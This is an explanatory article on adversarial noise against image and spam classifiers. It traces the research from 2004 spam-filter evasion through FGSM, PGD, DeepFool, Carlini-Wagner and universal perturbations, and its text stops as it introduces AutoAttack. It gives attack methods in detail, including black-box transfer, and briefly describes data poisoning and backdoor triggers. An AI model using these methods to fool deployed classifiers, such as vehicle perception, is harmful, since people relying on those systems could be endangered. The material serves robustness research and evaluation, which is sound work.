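# Adversarial noise against image and sensor classifiers, and its effect on the systems that use them

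## What a classifier computes and what counts as small noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical case, a picture of a robin that the image-recognition network VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Adding faint computed noise, which changes no colour value by more than 4/255 of its range, makes the network return a different label, although a person still sees the same robin.

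Such errors matter outside the laboratory because other systems act on what classifiers output. A car may brake, or a door may open, partly because of a label. Whether a wrong label causes a wrong action depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

### Images, scores and confidence

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in slides for a Stanford computer vision course, give the example of an 800 × 600 picture, which has 1,440,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Many classifiers use a smaller square of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes that researchers use for quick experiments, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Programs usually divide every number by 255 so that all values are between 0 and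 1. The picture is then a single point x in a space with 150,528 dimensions, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one score per class. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it as f with a subscript θ, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set by training. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the scores are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The converted values are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and people say the model is 73% confident of a cat. This confidence is a comparison between scores, so it is high whenever one score is well above the others, for whatever reason.

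### The loss and its gradient

Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For the cat above, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If "cat" fell to 0.45 and "dog" rose to 0.55, the loss would be 0.80 and the predicted class would change to "dog". During training, a program computes the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many labelled images.

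An attacker can use the same method to change the input instead of the parameters θ. According to lecture notes from MIT, training minimises the loss over θ, while an attack holds θ fixed and maximises the loss over a change δ to the input. The attacker therefore wants the gradient with respect to the image, which has one entry for each of the 150,528 values. The TensorFlow tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* describes this as finding how much each pixel contributes to the loss. For small changes, the loss moves by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in the matching pixel value. Attack algorithms make that sum large, whereas in random noise most of the terms cancel.

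The input gradient can also guide larger changes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient to increase the network's probability for "cat" until it passes 90%. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like noise to a person.

### Norms and budgets

The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each value in the image. A norm measures the size of δ by turning this list into a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Scionis and colleagues also measure L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and L0, the number of values that change.

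The choice matters a good deal. Here are two perturbations of a 224 × 224 colour image, one of which moves every value by 8/255 while the other moves a single value all the way from 0 to 1:

| Norm | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 12.2 | 1 |
| L1 | 4,722 | 1 |
| L0 | 150,528 | 1 |

By the L∞ norm the faint, spread-out noise is the smaller of the two. By the other three it is much the larger.

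The budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker's noise may have. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, according to Salvatore and colleagues. This lets each value change by up to eight steps on the original scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, because the result must still be a valid image. The same ε sets a different limit under another norm. An L2 budget of 8/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, would let each value move by about a seventh of a step, which rounding to whole numbers would erase.

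*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the norm and the radius as part of what "robust" means, and describes the usual norms as imperfect models of human perception. For example, hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Researchers who care about visibility therefore report other measures too. Guo and colleagues list several, including structural similarity, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Norms have stayed the standard because they are exact and anyone can check them. A patch is a visible pattern that may change the values within its own area freely, so its limits are set by the size and position of that area.

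### The attacker's problem

All the pieces of a formal statement are now in place. Given an image x whose correct class is y, the attacker looks for a δ such that

- the highest-scoring class of x + δ is not y,
- the norm of δ is at most ε, and
- every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1.

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as anything else. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance, such as a speed-limit sign, and succeeds only if t gets the highest score. The targeted goal is more demanding unless there are only two classes, in which case the two goals are the same.

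Another approach is to find the smallest δ that changes the class. Scionis and colleagues prefer this approach because a single answer covers every budget. The classification of an image withstands a budget ε exactly when the smallest perturbation that changes it is larger than ε.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate summarise how an attack performed over a whole test set. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack then fools it on 600 of those 900. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still gets right, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, and it depends on what counts as an attempt. It is 67% over the 900 images that the model had right, and 70% over all 1,000 if the 100 original mistakes count as successes. Guo and colleagues define it as successful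 adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples, which leaves unclear whether to include images the model already had wrong. Targeted and untargeted success rates are also not comparable with each other.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly, because an image counts as robust only if *no* perturbation within the budget changes its class, and nobody can try them all. With whole-number steps and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible settings, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may cause errors on some of those images. They use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that the public ranking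 RobustBench also uses. Against it, a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 0%.

Robust accuracy figures in the middle of the range are harder to interpret than a zero, because accuracy falls as ε grows, and it falls at different speeds for different models. Scionis and colleagues plot the whole curve of accuracy against ε and find that the choice of a single ε strongly affects which defence looks best. When they moved ε away from RobustBench's reference value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the ranking under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, all ten models shifted by at least two places under L∞.

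### Evasion, poisoning and the NIST taxonomy

The standard vocabulary for attacks of this kind comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the current edition (AI 100-2 E2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) separate predictive AI, which includes classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. They sort attacks on predictive AI by the stage at which the attacker steps in, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and knows. The goal may be to disrupt a service (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract private information (privacy).

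Adversarial examples are a form of *evasion*, in which the attacker acts after training, controls only the input, and aims to compromise the integrity of the model's output. In *poisoning*, the attacker acts during training by inserting or altering training examples or tampering with the model's parameters. A backdoor attack needs both stages: the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the trained model the same pattern. A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch can look identical, since either might be a sticker on a road sign, but only the backdoor requires a corrupted model. Guarding the training data therefore defends against poisoning but does not remove the weakness that evasion exploits.

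Evasion also includes attacks that don't use computed noise. Vassilev and colleagues describe real incidents in which people wore masks or wigs to get past ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims. In another case, researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and inspected them by hand. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The mathematics above therefore describes what a capable attacker could do, but attackers in practice may find methods that take less effort.

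### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, with little or none. The black-box category covers quite different situations, and it is clearer to count four levels:

- The attacker knows everything, including the model's structure and parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. This is the white-box case. It extends to knowledge of any defence in place, and an attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive.
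- The attacker can submit inputs and read the scores. Small test changes show which way the scores move, and from enough of them the attacker can estimate the gradient. NIST's term is *score-based*.
- The attacker can submit inputs but gets back only the final label. A single query then reveals only which side of a class boundary the input lies on. These attacks are *decision-based*.
- The attacker has no access to the model at all. What remains is to compute the noise on a surrogate, a model that the attacker controls, and hope that it transfers to the target.

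Grey-box attacks fall between the first level and the others. In these, the attacker knows, say, the structure of a model but not its parameters. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model, but few outsiders have the parameters of a commercial system. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A white-box result is therefore much better evidence about the model than about the danger it faces from any particular attacker.

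### From sensor to action

A classifier in use is one step in a longer chain, or pipeline. Self-driving cars have the most thoroughly studied one, and their version will serve for most other systems with a step or two left out:

1. **Sensor.** A camera delivers images. A lidar sends out laser pulses and returns a cloud of points in three dimensions. Radar measures distance, speed and angle with radio waves.
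2. **Preprocessing.** Software crops and resizes the data and rescales the values to fit the model's input.
3. **Classifier or detector.** A classifier gives one label to a whole image. A detector finds objects within it and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each, so noise can make it mislabel an object, miss one or report one that is not there.
4. **Tracker.** This step links detections from successive frames into objects that persist and move.
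5. **Planner.** It predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and a speed.
6. **Action.** A controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Many cars also combine data from several sensors, which is called fusion. This can happen early, on the raw data, or late, by matching the objects that separate detectors have found.

Two recent surveys of attacks on such vehicles, both labelled SoK ("systematization of knowledge"), differ in emphasis. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can cascade into a wrong plan and a dangerous manoeuvre. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, stress that a disturbance at the sensor matters only if it survives fusion and all the later modules and changes what the vehicle physically does. The two positions are compatible, but supporting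 them requires different evidence. The robust accuracy of 0% describes only step 3, because it was measured on digital images fed straight into the model, without a lens, a second sensor that could give a conflicting reading, or a next frame in which the noise had to work again.

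## From spam filters to image classifiers, 2004 to 2014

Researchers studied evasion for about a decade before it became known as a problem in image recognition. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its start to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. A spam filter has only two classes, and spammers lose money whenever it works, so people had an obvious reason to ask how it might fail.

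### Good words in bad emails

The standard filter of the time, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Classifiers that score an input by a weighted sum are called linear. Anyone who knows the weights can easily evade such a classifier, because the weights show which words to add.

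Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out a spammer's best strategy for evading a filter. Their attacker knows all the filter's weights, incurs a penalty for each change to a message, and looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that bring the message below the spam threshold. One of their test collections held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter originally missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. When the attacker could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

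Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack by estimating how likely it is that a spammer disguised some other message as the one received. When spammers added words to their messages, the filter missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. This result assumes that the filter's designer knows the attacker's costs and strategy, and that the attacker does not know the filter has changed. When the two sides took turns adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels, because words that the attacker overused stopped helping to disguise spam, then became useful again once the attacker dropped them.

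Spammers rarely know a filter's weights, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumed an attacker who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. This is now called a decision-based attack. The attacker starts with one blocked and one accepted message and turns one into the other, word by word, until the label flips. The messages just before and after the flip lie close to the filter's decision boundary, so adding a single word to one of them can reveal whether that word helps a message get past the filter.

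For linear classifiers whose inputs vary continuously, Lowd and Meek proved in 2005 that an attacker can approximate the weights with a manageable number of queries. With yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a word is present, even finding out which words matter can be computationally intractable. The attacker can still disguise a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words spammers would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They used 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by users to train two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which set their weights differently.

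| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public word counts, with no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| By queries, taking the first helpful words found | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| By queries, looking for the most helpful words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it gave very large weights to more words, so an attacker who could send queries needed to add fewer words to get past it. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was to retrain the filter often on messages that included the attack.

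The recipient could see all of these changes. A spammer can add a paragraph of irrelevant text as long as the sales pitch is still readable.

### Following the gradient

These filters were all linear, and nonlinear classifiers seemed likely to hold up better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. The detector was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training examples and can therefore draw a curved boundary. Its designers guessed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert, but according to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was a poor test because it suited linear classifiers.

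A better test followed in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient of the classifier's score. Call the score g(x), with positive values meaning "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the distance between two samples and d_max is the budget. The algorithm computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, moves the sample back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats. It requires only that g has a gradient. The attacker aims for the lowest score within the budget, since a sample that barely crosses the boundary would fail after a slight change of threshold.

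Their demonstration on images used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels each. The attack made the classifier label a "3" as a "7", although the altered picture only weakly resembled a 7. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on nonlinear algorithms, but the digit experiment used a linear SVM.

The evidence on nonlinear classifiers came from detectors of malicious PDF files, which used counts of about 100 keywords as features. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because deleting content can break a file. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear SVM almost every time, while an SVM with an RBF kernel took more. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either SVM, largely because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, where the gradient was too small to guide the search.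 When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which rewarded similarity to known legitimate files, the search could make progress in these flat regions and evaded the networks much more often.

They also tested attackers who did not have the target model. These attackers queried the target to label 100 samples, trained a surrogate on them, and attacked the surrogate instead. Without the similarity term, their success rate was only slightly lower than that of attackers with full knowledge.

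### Szegedy and the ostriches

According to Biggio and Roli, the paper that made the subject famous began as an attempt to see what deep networks had learned, not as security research. The researchers looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change how a network classified it. They expected to see the object or its background change, but they found noise that was almost impossible to see.

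Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for these pictures. In the notation used so far, they took an image x and a chosen wrong class t, and looked for the δ that would

minimise the L2 norm of δ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The condition f(x + δ) = t is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a smoother problem:

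minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t), with the same limits on the values.

Minimising this sum favours noise that is small and causes the chosen error. The number c sets the balance between the two, and the authors searched for a value at which the image was just classified as t. They minimised the sum for each value of c with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how the function curves. Because a neural network's loss has many local minima, this method finds small noise, but not necessarily the smallest possible.

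They applied this to three groups of models:

- On MNIST they attacked linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.
- On ImageNet they attacked AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning the leading method in image recognition.
- They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned from some 10 million YouTube images without labels, and on which they trained a detector for cars.

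The method found a close adversarial example for every image tested. The researchers measured the noise by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared change per value) on a scale from 0 to 1. For AlexNet it averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and AlexNet classified a series of unrelated objects in the paper's pictures as "ostrich". Fooling the MNIST models took noise of between 0.058 and 0.14, roughly 15 to 36 steps. The 0.14 was for a linear classifier with weights kept so small that it misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. For comparison, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

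If the noise worked only because of accidents of one training run, it should not affect a network trained separately. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They computed noise for A on the test images and tested all three networks on the altered images. The table gives the error rates.

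| Noise added to the test images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A, smallest that works (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same noise enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At its smallest size, the noise fooled the network trained on different images only 5.9% of the time, though that was still more than twice the rate for random noise. Enlarging the noise made the effect clear, but transfer between networks was uneven, and enlarged noise computed for network C fooled network A only 27% of the time. Later attackers made transfer a practical method against models they could not inspect.

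Szegedy and colleagues showed that for practically every image, there are very similar images that the network misclassifies. Researchers had assumed, mostly without saying so, that a network good at classifying new photographs would be most reliable on images almost identical to those it already got right, because tiny changes don't turn one object into another. Some had argued that deep networks generalise much further, for example to the same object seen from a new angle, which changes the pixels far more.

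"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggests that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so rare that random sampling almost never hits one, yet so densely scattered that there is one near every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. The paper also gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. This product is only an upper limit for the whole network, so it doesn't prove that any particular change grows that much, but a small product would have ruled out adversarial examples within some distance of an image.

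### The fast gradient sign method

A year later three researchers at Google, one of them Szegedy, published a much cheaper attack and a different explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with the straight-line approximation of the loss. With g for the input gradient, adding δ changes the loss by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ may be anything between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry. If the first three entries are 0.3, −0.002 and −1.1, the changes are +ε, −ε and −ε. The second entry is tiny, but the budget limits only the largest change, so moving that value by the full amount costs nothing extra. The adversarial example is

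x + ε·sign(gradient).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation per image, whereas the earlier method ran an optimiser many times. However, it relies on the straight-line approximation all the way out to ε.

The paper's illustration became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classifies a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one application of the method with ε = 0.007, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image on the scale GoogLeNet uses, the photograph looks the same, but GoogLeNet classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

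On the MNIST test set with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9%, and that of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range and plainly visible, though people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues defended using a change this large, arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank.

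### Too linear, or not linear enough?

Deep networks were commonly thought to be highly nonlinear at the time, according to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, and researchers first guessed that this nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but in a linear function with many inputs, many tiny changes can add up.

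A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, the size of a 224 × 224 colour image, shows how strong the effect can be. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let every input move by ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. If each input moves in the direction of its weight's sign, all the contributions are positive and the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 47.

Now choose the direction of each move by tossing a coin. The contributions mostly cancel, and the average change in the score is zero. For independent random terms the variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number:

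√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 388 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.12.

The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms, and a person would see the same faint grain in both. One moves the score 388 times as far as the other typically does, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, the same weights and budget give score changes of 0.96 and 0.017, a ratio of about 55.

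Real networks also withstand random noise better than computed noise of the same size. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) tested four networks that correctly classified an average of 81.8% of a set of ImageNet images. Moving every value randomly up or down by 0.02 had no effect on the networks' decisions. Noise of the same size computed on one of the four cut the average to 63.3%, and noise averaged over 270 other networks cut it to 13.2%.

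Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when they increased ε step by step along the gradient-sign direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range. This does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets. The linear view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so noise aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. In one test, they altered digits to attack a maxout network and also gave them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

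The toy case uses equal weights, which favour the attacker most. In general, aligned noise moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and random noise moves it by about ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the two reaches √n only when all n weights are the same size. If only 1,000 of the 150,528 weights were nonzero, the ratio would be at most about 32. Inputs that are already fully black or white can also move in only one direction, so some of the aligned changes are impossible.

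The calculation also leaves out the correct class's initial lead. A shift of 47 means little if scores ordinarily differ by hundreds. The weights may also shrink as images grow. If a sharper picture has four times as many pixels and each gets a quarter of the weight, aligned noise moves the score no further than before.

Deep networks are not linear, but many are made up of linear pieces, each valid in its own region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed into other regions, with more bends than along a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. It does refute the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example share a single linear piece, but it does not refute a looser one. A function can bend many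 times and still climb steadily in one direction, and FGSM would hardly work if the gradient at the starting image did not help predict what happens at distance ε. Several rival explanations have appeared since 2014, and Menn and colleagues still found no consensus on the cause in 2022.

The linear account also does not explain why training produces such sensitive functions. A purely linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. A network with enough hidden units can, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, but ordinary training does not require it to. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) make much the same argument eleven years later in *A decade of adversarial examples*. They reason that people read the altered images correctly, so a function that ignores the noise must exist, and a large enough network could approximate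 it. They consider "attack" a misleading word for what they see as a failure of training.

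## Computing the noise with full knowledge of the model, 2015 onward

By the end of 2014 an attacker could use either the fast but crude gradient sign method or the slower optimiser-based attack of Szegedy and colleagues. From 2015 onward researchers built white-box attacks that make better use of full access to a model.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) splits the single big step into many small ones and recomputes the gradient before each. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, credit it to Kurakin and colleagues and to Madry and colleagues, and call it the most popular white-box attack of the time. The name is a little misleading, since the attacker climbs the loss. Under an L∞ budget the procedure is as follows:

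1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original.
4. Pull back any value that has left the valid range from 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

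In this example, a pixel has a value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, so it must stay between 112 and 128. The random start adds 5.

| Round | Sign of the gradient entry | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 125 |
| 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 3 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | − | 124 | 124 |

The sign flips in round 3 because all the other pixel values have changed too, and the loss now rises in a different direction. The one-step method would have raised this value from 120 to 128 and left it there. Step 4 matters only near the ends of the scale. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

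The random start helps because the loss has many separate peaks, and a climb from a single point may end on a low one. Testers often run the attack from several different starts and count it as successful on an image if any run fools the classifier. For example, Durgule (2026) used three starts per image and 20 steps of a quarter of ε each in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*.

### DeepFool and the shortest way out

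PGD searches for any perturbation within a fixed size limit that causes an error. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

For a linear classifier with two classes, elementary geometry gives the exact size and direction of the smallest noise that reaches the decision boundary. Let f(x) be the score of image x, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let w be the list of weights. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Its distance from the image is |f(x)| divided by the L2 norm of w, and the shortest path to it is parallel to w.

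With more than two classes, there is one boundary per rival class, and the nearest may not be the runner-up's. Suppose the scores are 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The gap between cat and dog is 1, and the gap between cat and truck is 5. If the gradients of these gaps have norms 2 and 20, dividing each gap by its norm gives a distance of 1/2 = 0.5 to the dog boundary and 5/20 = 0.25 to the truck boundary. Changing the label to "truck" therefore takes less noise than changing it to "dog", even though truck has a much lower score.

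A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then increases the total noise by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method, but took 0.8 seconds each to compute instead of 0.08. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it uses the L2 norm, for which the older method was not designed, and gives that method one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. DeepFool's gain over the optimiser-based attack of 2013 was mostly speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two found noise of nearly the same size, but DeepFool needed 1.1 seconds per image and the optimiser more than 50.

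### The Carlini and Wagner attack

DeepFool accepts any wrong class and has no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, aimed at a chosen class t and searched much harder. They wanted to break a published defence that had stopped all the earlier attacks they tried on it. The version for the L2 norm solves

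minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ).

As in the 2013 objective, the first term keeps the noise small and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls as the score for class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classies, and with κ = 0 it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, the optimiser continues until the score for t is higher by κ, which makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser change w freely.

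Szegedy and colleagues used the loss as their second term, which depends on the probabilities that the softmax, a network's final operation, computes from the scores. Carlini and Wagner used the scores themselves. They found that along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target class's score rises almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one probability-based objective, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. A weight c large enough to start the search therefore soon becomes hundreds of thousands of times too large, and the size of the noise then has almost no effect on the optimisation.

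They compared seven candidates for f on handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes. Three of the five based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time in the tanh version, while the two based on raw scores always succeeded. The comparison took a lot of computation, with 20 values of c and 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

The finished attack produced the chosen misclassification on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the noise had an average L2 norm of 0.96 when the target class was random. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 image, that is about half a step per value on the 0 to 255 scale. When any wrong class counted as success, the average was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, so DeepFool's perturbations were not minimal. The L2 attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks,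 but no attack took longer than a few minutes.

### One pattern for most images

All of these methods compute new noise for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one fixed pattern could change the label of most pictures. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of training images. When the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to compute the smallest addition that would, adds it, and clips the total to the size limit. It repeats this over the whole set until the pattern changes the label of the desired share of images.

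The patterns computed from 10,000 training images, with pixel values changed by at most 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, altered the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images were enough for a pattern that worked on more than 30% of new pictures, even though most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes contributed no training image. These figures count changed labels, which differ slightly from errors because some of the networks' original labels were already wrong.

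Such a pattern has to be much stronger than noise made for one picture. Its L2 norm was capped at about 4% of a typical image's, roughly 20 times what DeepFool needed per image on GoogLeNet. But the attacker does all the computing in advance and needs neither a gradient nor access to the picture during the attack. The patterns also worked on other networks, though to varying degrees. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, while one computed for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%.

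Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that the classifier assigned most of the altered pictures to a few "dominant" classes, although they had not programmed their algorithm to target those classes. They suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of images.

### Why one attack is not enough

These attacks let researchers measure robust accuracy, but the result depends on which attack they choose and how they set it up. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search missed noise that would have fooled the model.

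Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. With most settings of the step size, the loss stops rising after a few rounds, so running the attack for longer adds little, and an attack of 1,000 steps may be no stronger than one of 50. The loss causes trouble when the classifier's scores are large. Multiplying the scores 4, 3 and −1 by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but it brings the probability of "cat" so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every gradient entry was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

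Two attacks that work equally well overall may succeed on different images. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, ran PGD and a fixed-budget version of the Carlini and Wagner attack against the same network. Each attack fooled the network on about 56% of test images, but 1.8% of the images worked only for PGD and 1.6% only for the other attack.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, therefore runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

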